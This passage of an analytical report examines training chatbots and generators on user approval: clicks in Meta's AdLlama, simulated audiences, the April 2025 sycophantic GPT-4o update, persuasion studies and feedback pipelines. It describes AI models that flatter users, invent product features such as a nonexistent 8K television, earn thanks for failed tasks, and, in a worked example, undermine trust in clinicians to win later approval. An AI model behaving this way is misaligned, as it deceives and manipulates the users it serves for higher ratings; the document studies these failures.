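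Automatic checks also tend to be weakest for vulnerable customers, who need them most. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 83% of the time when it read both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose language models used as judges were right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On replies from the open models, the detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to matched customers. They suggest that this is because a comforting sentence and a manipulative one can use mostly the same words.

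Outside researchers have begun to get some access to conversation data. In the pilot that Anthropic describes, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams chose their own questions and could publish unflattering findings, but they saw only grouped summaries. Anthropic removed or redacted 2% to 3% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. It had picked teams it already knew and found the process slow and expensive. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the usage data that AI companies publish, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

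Researchers can also ask users for their own logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did this with people whose conversations had fed delusions, and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Researchers can see in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person, but they can't tell from these logs how common such conversations are, because the participants came forward after something had gone wrong.

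A developer can check its chatbot more easily than a platform can check its catalogue, but outsiders can check a chatbot less easily than a catalogue. The developer's access helps little if it doesn't look, and the developer gains from higher approval. Public complaints are a weak substitute for the developer's checks when the harm is targeted. The sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025 went to users in general, so many people could notice it. If it had flattered only the most suggestible 2%, most of the people affected would have been pleased with it.

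## What happened when models wrote for clicks, votes and thumbs-up

Most of the evidence about approval training comes from simulated users or from ratings that weren't used for training. A few companies have trained models on the reactions of real users and described the results. Meta has published a detailed account of a model that learned from clicks how to write advertisements.

### Facebook ads written for clicks

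Facebook's tool for creating ads has a feature called Text Generation. An advertiser writes a first version of the text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The feature combines a generator with a recommender, and the advertiser decides which text passes from one to the other.

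Meta's ad-text feature began in November 2023 with a model that imitated good ad copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks. Advertisers had long tested several human-written versions of the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of these versions and trained a reward model to predict which version in each pair had the higher click rate, the share of views that led to a click.

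The reward model was right only about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen. Noisy labels probably explain some of the errors. Meta required at least 2,000 views per version. At a click rate of 3%, that many views produce about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance, so in a close pair the version with more clicks may well be the worse text.

Meta then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score for AdLlama's texts, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate good ads. The training score included penalties for length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long, and for KL divergence from the reference model. Even so, the reward model's score kept rising after the writing had started to get worse, becoming irrelevant or repetitive. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Meta's researchers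 chose which saved version to release with the help of a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments.

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. After statistical adjustment, the click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% range for the gain from under 1% to about 13%. The unadjusted gap was larger, 3.44% against 3.04%. Training on clicks very probably raised the click rate, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

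Both groups used the same delivery system, so the gain came from changing the model that wrote the suggestions, but it may not have come from better wording alone. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads, which gave the delivery system more to choose from. If click rates are normally distributed across versions, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five averages 1.16, even if the writing is no better. The published results don't separate the effect of better wording from the effect of more variations.

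Neither the paper nor its supplement reports any measure of accuracy or deception. The researchers call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which they considered too rare to train on, and a purchase is only a proxy for the buyer's benefit. They say the machine-written examples used to train the earlier models contained more invented details than human-written ones, but they don't report how often AdLlama invented anything. An advertiser has to approve each text and would probably notice a false claim about its own product, but it might not reject one that attracted customers.

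AdLlama also went through only part of the feedback loop that makes the effects of approval training compound. The reward model learned from ads that people had written, and Meta did not retrain it on the clicks that AdLlama's own ads received. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing so in future, partly because the model might then find formats that are missing from the historical data. New formats could improve the ads, but they could also take the model further into kinds of ads where the reward model's errors matter.

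### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens to honesty when models compete for an audience. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

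For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou used these reactions to train the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. Text feedback did the same and also trained it to predict what each person thought of both messages. Each task had 1,024 training examples and 1,024 different ones for testing.

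Both methods usually made the messages more popular. When simulated readers compared posts from the original Qwen model with posts from the version trained on text feedback, they chose the trained version's posts 57.5% of the time. El and Zou describe this as a 7.5% engagement boost. They then asked GPT-4o to check every message for harmful behaviour, with these results:

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, original | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and thoughts | Llama, original | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and thoughts |
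|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

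The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell under both methods. Most of the other rates rose, usually by less than two percentage points.

The abstract also pairs some gains and harms that come from different models. It lists a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained on text feedback, but both increases came from Qwen trained on winners only, which gained 2.4 points. For social media, the gain and the harm come from the same model.

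GPT-4o flagged a post as disinformation if it contained any number or statistic absent from the source text. One flagged post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from 78 to 80. This test would also flag a correct figure that the writing model remembered from elsewhere, but would miss a false statement without numbers. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which are common in human-written speeches.

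These rates also vary by chance more than one would expect from the percentages. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The original models had not learned from either audience, but Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%. After training on text feedback, Qwen reached 4.79% in both experiments, an increase of 189% in the first and 77% in the second. Llama's apparent improvement in the first experiment nearly disappeared in the second.

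The trained models gained at least as much popularity on average with the second audience, but the harm was less consistent. Averaged over both models and both methods, populist language rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The effect of training on honesty therefore depends on what the audience rewards, as Shapira and colleagues' condition for sycophancy implies.

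The training applied very little selection. Even if posts with invented numbers had won every comparison they entered, a model that perfectly imitated the winners would have written them at most twice as often as before, going from 1.66% to 3.3% for Qwen. The measured rates were higher. Chance may explain the difference, or the fine-tuning may have made the model less careful in ways unrelated to the audience. The experiment had no control model trained on randomly picked messages, and one would have helped to settle this.

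The simulated audience could not penalize most false claims because it saw the messages without the source. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer who found that the case was not silicone might return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might reduce the effect for this reason. But people click before they receive the product, so training on clicks would have much the same problem as training on the simulated audience.

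The researchers tested one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches from the original Llama model with pitches from the version trained on text feedback, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result of 55.9%. The reported p-value treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The human test covered only sales, and it measured which pitches people preferred, not whether those pitches were more misleading.

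El and Zou also tried to train a commercial model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

The GPT-4o update brought approval training to a much larger audience. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

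OpenAI published a second, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company said it scores replies in training with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

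Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one example that circulated, a user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

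Approval influenced the update twice, as a training signal and as a reason to release it. The A/B test could not reveal that approval was a poor proxy, because it also measured approval. Meta's test of AdLlama has the same limitation, because Meta trained the model to raise click rates and then judged it by them. The testers' unease was the only check in OpenAI's account that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

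*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI put performance metrics ahead of this objection. In the inquiry that followed, staff concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

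Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI went back to the previous version, a late March update known as GG, which Altman, the company's chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. A model's skills and manners are stored in the same weights, so a company that restores an older version to remove a bad habit also loses whatever the model has learned since.

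The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. These cases do not show what the April update did, because they span a longer period and several versions of the model, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. The episode as a whole also doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once, published no measurements of sycophancy with and without the ratings, and hasn't said how much weight they had. Its two statements differ on whether the ratings were new, since the first describes training on them as normal practice and the second describes them as an addition to this update.

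Return visits are also a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot benefits its users. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that tries to increase use may end up with more users who are doing badly.

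OpenAI nevertheless kept the measure. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and recognized distress better, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Models against expert persuaders

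One worry is that a generator trained on approval might become better at winning people over than any human writer. Some models already seem to be better at it in conversation, without any special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a chatbot for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The chatbots were commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information.

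The human side included 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the proposals, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the chatbots moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then studied the chatbots' methods for two four-hour sessions did slightly better, but the improvement may have been chance. In a later experiment with real money, the chatbots raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

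The advantage came mainly from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the chatbots write replies of about 50 words at human speed, the chatbots did no better than the coached debaters.

These experiments show what existing models can do when someone asks them to persuade. They don't show how much further training on people's reactions would add, though a company that trained a model on donations would start with one that already outperforms professional fundraisers. They also don't show that a chatbot persuades better than anything a recommender could offer, because they compared chatbots with debaters typing replies under time pressure, not with finished films or essays. A documentary can also convey a lot of information, though it can't answer a viewer's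 particular objection.

Persuasion is also a different goal from approval. The chatbots in these experiments tried to change people's opinions, whereas a sycophantic chatbot gets its thumbs-up by leaving them unchanged. Among people who initially opposed the proposal in the first two experiments, 48% of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person.

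### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of only AI-generated videos. Meta's feed, Vibes, was part of its Meta AI app, while OpenAI's was a separate app called Sora that resembled TikTok. In both, people made clips by describing what they wanted, and others scrolled through them.

This kind of AI video feed is a recommender whose videos cost unusually little to make. Users choose what to ask for, and a video that does well may inspire imitations, as it does on any platform. The four premises apply to the video model itself only if the company also trains that model on viewers' reactions. If it did, what people watched would change the videos the model generated next, creating a closed loop.

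The commercial record is mixed. Downloads of OpenAI's Sora social app peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to figures quoted in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the app's closure in March 2026, and the product was unavailable from 26 April, according to the notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI gave no reason at first, but Constantin (2026) later reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that the app had used too much computing power.

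Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes concern over realistic fake videos and images of people who had not consented, and OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after their families objected. The harm began with users' requests for these videos, so the complaints about Sora had little to do with errors in an approval signal.

In February 2026, Meta began testing its Vibes feed as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta says that people keep coming back to the feed, but El Universal's *Meta lanza Vibes, su nueva app de videos creados con IA* notes that the company has not released figures. Sora's falling downloads might suggest that people tire of generated video, while Meta's statement suggests the opposite. Without retention figures for both apps, we can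 learn little from either about how well generated video holds people's attention, and even less about whether a model trained on viewers' reactions would harm them more than a ranking does.

### Selecting and writing under the same signal

None of these cases compares selecting with writing for the same proxy and audience. AdLlama comes closest, because both groups of advertisers reached Facebook users through the same delivery system, but both also had a model that wrote suggestions. Meta's test did not include a group limited to human-written variations, which would have shown how many clicks selection alone could get.

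Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because a language model wrote the candidates for both methods.

Chai, which runs a companion chatbot app, used selection in a similar way with real users. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described how the company trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations and used it to discard low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. They reported that people talked for longer and returned more often. Chai optimized for engagement without using these signals to train the model that wrote the replies. The study measured engagement, so it does not show whether users were better off.

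A direct comparison would need three groups of advertisers with the same products and the same budget for showing ads. The first would choose among texts written by people, the second among texts from an unchanged model, and the third among texts from a model trained on clicks. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of having a model write the ads, and comparing the last two would show the effect of training it on clicks. Every group would have to run the same number of variations, or the extra choice would distort the comparison, as it may have done with AdLlama. Researchers would also have to check a sample of the ads against the products, since click rates alone cannot show which group misled its customers most.

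## Does richer text feedback reduce the danger?

That experiment would rely on clicks for every group of advertisers, and a click reveals little about why anyone clicked. Chatbot companies can learn more because their users write back. Suppose the woman with the bad back doesn't press thumbs-up but replies, "You never asked whether the pain goes down my leg, and it does." The company now knows which question the chatbot failed to ask. If she returns a month later and writes that running made things worse, the company also knows how the advice turned out, whereas the video app would have logged the same nine minutes of watching whatever the outcome.

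If users' words and reported outcomes make a chatbot's proxy much more accurate than a recommender's, the chatbot could be safer even though it can produce a wider range of content. People also write follow-up messages for their own reasons, so the company gets this feedback without asking.

### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | When a company gets it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
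| Click | The title or picture attracted the person | At every choice | Whether the content was any good |
| Watch time | The person kept watching | For every video opened | Whether interest, worry or inattention kept them there |
| Survey answer | The person's opinion on the question asked | When the company asks and the person answers | Anything the company didn't ask about |
| Thumbs-up | The person liked the reply | When the person bothers to press it | Which part they liked, and why |
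| Follow-up message | What was wrong, missing or unclear | In many longer conversations | Errors the person missed |
| Reported outcome | What happened after the person acted | When the person comes back to report it | What would have happened otherwise |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail helps a model fix errors. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each. In one example, it removed the condition from a command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, with either no feedback or one of three kinds of message. The table shows the share of errors it fixed.

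| Feedback | Small model (Qwen3-8B) | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| The answer is wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

Telling the models only that the answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, gave roughly a third of the gain from a full correction. But the feedback in this test was always accurate, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the messages. With real users' messages, the share of fixed problems rose from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. Those figures are less reliable, because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human annotators and checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked, which favours any answer written after seeing the request.

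Some corrections also apply only to the user who gives them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not pointing out a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

### Turning conversations into training data

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built a pipeline that turns ordinary conversations into pairs of better and worse replies. They started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4 looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found feedback in about 12.8% of the conversations, and labelled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. The main version of the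 pipeline then handled each complaint in four steps:

1. The reply that drew the complaint became the worse reply of a pair.
2. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers.
3. GPT-4 wrote a new reply to fit that summary, with an added instruction that it should be safe. This became the better reply.
4. A smaller model learned to imitate the better replies and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

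The user rejected one reply in each pair and never saw the other, so the unseen reply is a guess about what they would have approved of.

This produced 20,281 pairs. Training on them raised the small model Phi 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on a standard dataset for which GPT-4 both wrote and judged the replies, so most of the gain didn't depend on users. Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the user pairs than with the standard dataset. The advantage of the user pairs was clearer on tasks from conversations in which users had complained, where Llama 3 trained on them won 45.5% of comparisons against the version trained on the standard dataset and lost 38.8%.

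Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, sometimes after reading the complaint and sometimes from the original question alone, and two small models learned to imitate the rewrites. With the WildChat data, using rewrites informed by the complaint raised one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which uses longer, more detailed requests, it lowered the same model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other model's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write detailed requests have already said what they want, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. Training only on whether users had praised or complained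 did little for the first model on the short questions and made it worse on the long ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that the way researchers score replies hides much of the benefit of text feedback. They looked at 215 real cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the user's problem only when it could read the user's message. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in just 34% of them, and their analysis suggests that it favoured changes of style over changes of substance. They didn't train any models, so their work doesn't show whether better scoring would reverse Liu and colleagues' result. If they are right, the problem also affects any pipeline that relies on such a judge to choose the better reply.

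*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use a separate judge. It gives the model the user's next message along with the original question, and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the reply the model had already written. Training reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages the rest. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint makes "yes" more likely and the extra words less likely. If the next message is about something else, such as a multiplication problem, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

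Training on about 50,000 exchanges raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%, with small gains on the other tests. Training on unfiltered conversations raised the score to only 50.7%, and results on hard math and coding questions fell slightly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes a hidden reward of the user who wrote the message. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses past feedback to steer a model toward one user's preferences, defines a similar quantity as the user's subjective satisfaction with a reply. It assumes that follow-ups are, on average, attempts to increase that satisfaction. Even a company that read users' messages perfectly would therefore learn only how satisfied they were, and the woman may be fully satisfied with advice that harms her back.

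### Harm that users have not noticed

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users can't see the result. Small language models worked as customer-service agents that could change bookings and orders. Each night they trained on the conversations that a separate model judged to have gone well, based on the customer's reactions. Another model played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made the change.

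The separate model read the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it passed on for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. As Kongsilp puts it, "a reaction carries no information the user did not have." The experiment was small, with simulated customers and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, but the problem doesn't depend on model size. In Anthropic's data, too, conversations that left someone with a false belief got more than the usual share of thumbs-up ratings.

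Text feedback should therefore help most where users can check the answer themselves. A programmer whose code crashes will usually paste in the error message. But someone who gets bad advice about an illness, a contract or a quarrel with a sister may never connect the advice with what followed.

### Ratings given before the outcome

Users' messages are also open to influence by the reply they describe. A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, and much of what the user knows when making it comes from the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the two quantities:

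rating now = benefit the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation

rating in hindsight = judgment after the user has acted and seen the result

A generator can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, without making anything better.

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots as shopping assistants, using simulated customers. The assistant saw a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. When training used the customer's immediate reaction as feedback, ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant learned to tell a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had 8K, when none did.

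In their alternative, a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and rates the conversation only after seeing a simulation of whether the product meets the customer's needs. The simulation can be wrong, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence about the product, so a false claim can't improve the simulated result. An assistant could still learn to steer customers toward products that the simulation overrates.

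Both kinds of assistant were then tested on 200 people. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
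| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is the best evidence that a richer signal can make a generator safer, though it comes from a task in which a single fact determines whether the advice was good. Back pain, by contrast, takes months to develop and has many causes, so a simulation would have to guess at them. The participants who bought nothing also learned nothing more before they gave their second rating, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower for it. Williams and Carroll's booking chatbot had learned to do this.

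Richer text feedback given at the time isn't a substitute for knowing the outcome. When El and Zou trained models on their simulated audience's written reactions, the models did not reliably invent fewer figures.

### Mistakes in reading the feedback

Most of these pipelines use a language model to interpret what users write, and the model makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in each of 108 conversations. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. GPT-4 did better in Shi and colleagues' study, where it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though even people find some messages ambiguous.

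Random misreadings mostly slow learning down. Misreadings that lean one way are worse because training repeats them, and polite messages tend to be misread as approval. In another experiment by Kongsilp, a very small model shopped online for simulated users. One user thanked it warmly for trying, though it had bought nothing, and the model that read the reactions gave this message its top score. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when they had trained on one to three such messages, and the shopping model almost stopped buying anything. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have much worse final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81).

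Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checks whether a message contains a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite refusals and complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also accepted fewer genuine approvals, 59% instead of 70%. After two weeks, four of the five new runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 of runs trained on the true outcome. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the runs trained on the true outcome stayed near 62. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few lessons, since nearly all the remaining ones were correct. These results somewhat overstate how well the stricter reader works, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the polite refusals and tested it on the same simulated users.

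A reader that interprets feedback accurately can also pass on approval that no company should want. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In some of these, users were thanking models for going along with requests that the models should have refused. Shi and colleagues added their safety instruction for this reason, but say it isn't foolproof. Checking the conversations with another model isn't foolproof either, since subtler manipulation got past Williams and Carroll's filter.

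### Errors that more information leaves in place

The woman's feedback can go wrong because she doesn't know that the advice was bad, because she knows but doesn't say so, or because the company's model misreads what she says. A text box makes it easier for her to complain, and a better language model is less likely to misread her complaint. Neither helps if she doesn't know the advice was bad. In that case, the company needs her to report the outcome later, or someone else to check the advice, such as a physiotherapist who reviews a sample of replies.

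Reading feedback more accurately can even make the remaining error spread faster. In the earlier example of a rare trait, flattering replies that won 70% of comparisons took about 20 rounds of training to reach half of all replies. Suppose the reading model reverses one verdict in five at random. The flattering replies then seem to win only 62% of the time, and take about 32 rounds to reach half. A model that read every verdict correctly would bring that back to 20. It would also speed up the spread of good traits, so the net effect depends on how often users' sincere opinions match their interests.

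Personal feedback works even faster. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, another model judged the retrained chatbot's replies closer to that preference than the original chatbot's more than 85% of the time. This speed is useful for style, but the chatbot would adapt just as fast to a user who wants every suspicion confirmed. The researchers warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

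### What recommenders can ask

Recommenders can also use written feedback. A video platform can ask viewers the next day whether a video helped, and it can process their comments. Milli and colleagues' feeds based on stated preferences were a step in this direction, with mixed results. Some recommenders have better data on outcomes than a chatbot does. An online shop records which products customers send back, while a chatbot that advised on the same purchase can get this information only if the customer returns to the conversation. The chatbot's advantage is therefore a matter of degree. Its users comment on a specific reply, often within a minute, whereas most video viewers never write anything.

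A chatbot's developer can also act on complaints by retraining the model. The developer can train it to ask about leg pain if many users write that it should have, and can just as easily train it to stop asking if many write that the question worried them.

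## Does judging one reply at a time reduce the danger?

When a company retrains a chatbot on ratings or complaints, it often scores each reply by itself, ignoring anything that happens on later turns or visits. If a reply makes the woman with the bad back so dependent on the chatbot that she returns every day for a month, those visits add nothing to the reply's score, so training doesn't favour the reply for causing them. A recommender trained to maximize her watching over the whole month is rewarded when she returns, so it can score higher by changing what she wants. On this view, a chatbot that learns from single replies could be safer than a recommender that learns from months of behaviour, even though the chatbot writes its own content.

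### One visit and two visits

Let u be the user's state, which covers her tastes, her beliefs and her trust in the chatbot. Let r(u, y) be the approval that reply y gets from a user in that state. Single-response training solves this problem:

choose θ to maximize the average of r(u, y)

Training over many visits solves a different one:

choose θ to maximize the average of r(u₁, y₁) + γ × r(u₂, y₂) + γ² × r(u₃, y₃) + …

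The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each visit counts compared with the one before. The user's state on the second visit, u₂, depends partly on the first reply. A reply can therefore raise the total by changing the user who will judge the next one. If γ is 0, only the first visit counts.

Suppose the chatbot can answer the woman in two ways. A careful reply refers her to a physiotherapist and leaves her judgement as it was. An undermining reply says that clinicians rarely understand backs and that she should bring her questions to the chatbot instead. The undermining reply puts some people off, but the woman then stops checking the chatbot's advice with anyone else and approves of nearly everything it writes.

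| First reply | Chance of a thumbs-up, first visit | Chance of a thumbs-up, second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 80% | 1.60 |
| Undermining | 70% | 95% | 1.65 |

Single-response training favors the careful reply. Training that counts both visits favors the undermining reply whenever the discount factor γ is above two-thirds, including when the visits count equally. The undermining reply loses approval once but gains it on every later visit. Even if it never got a thumbs-up on the first visit, its total approval would be higher after six more visits without discounting.

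Judging one reply at a time protects only against replies that get less approval at first. If the undermining reply got a thumbs-up 85% of the time on the first visit, single-response training would favour it too. If both replies got 80%, training would favour neither. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and it may still occur by accident.

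### Recommenders that learned to change their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed in simulation that recommenders can learn this kind of investment. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users picked items from a list, and their tastes drifted toward those they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

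The researchers trained one recommender, which they call myopic, to maximize engagement one step at a time, and another to maximize it over the whole sequence. They then judged the chosen items by the user's current tastes, the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender over the whole sequence, but included all three measures in its training score.

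| Tastes used to judge the items | Myopic | Whole sequence | Whole sequence, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

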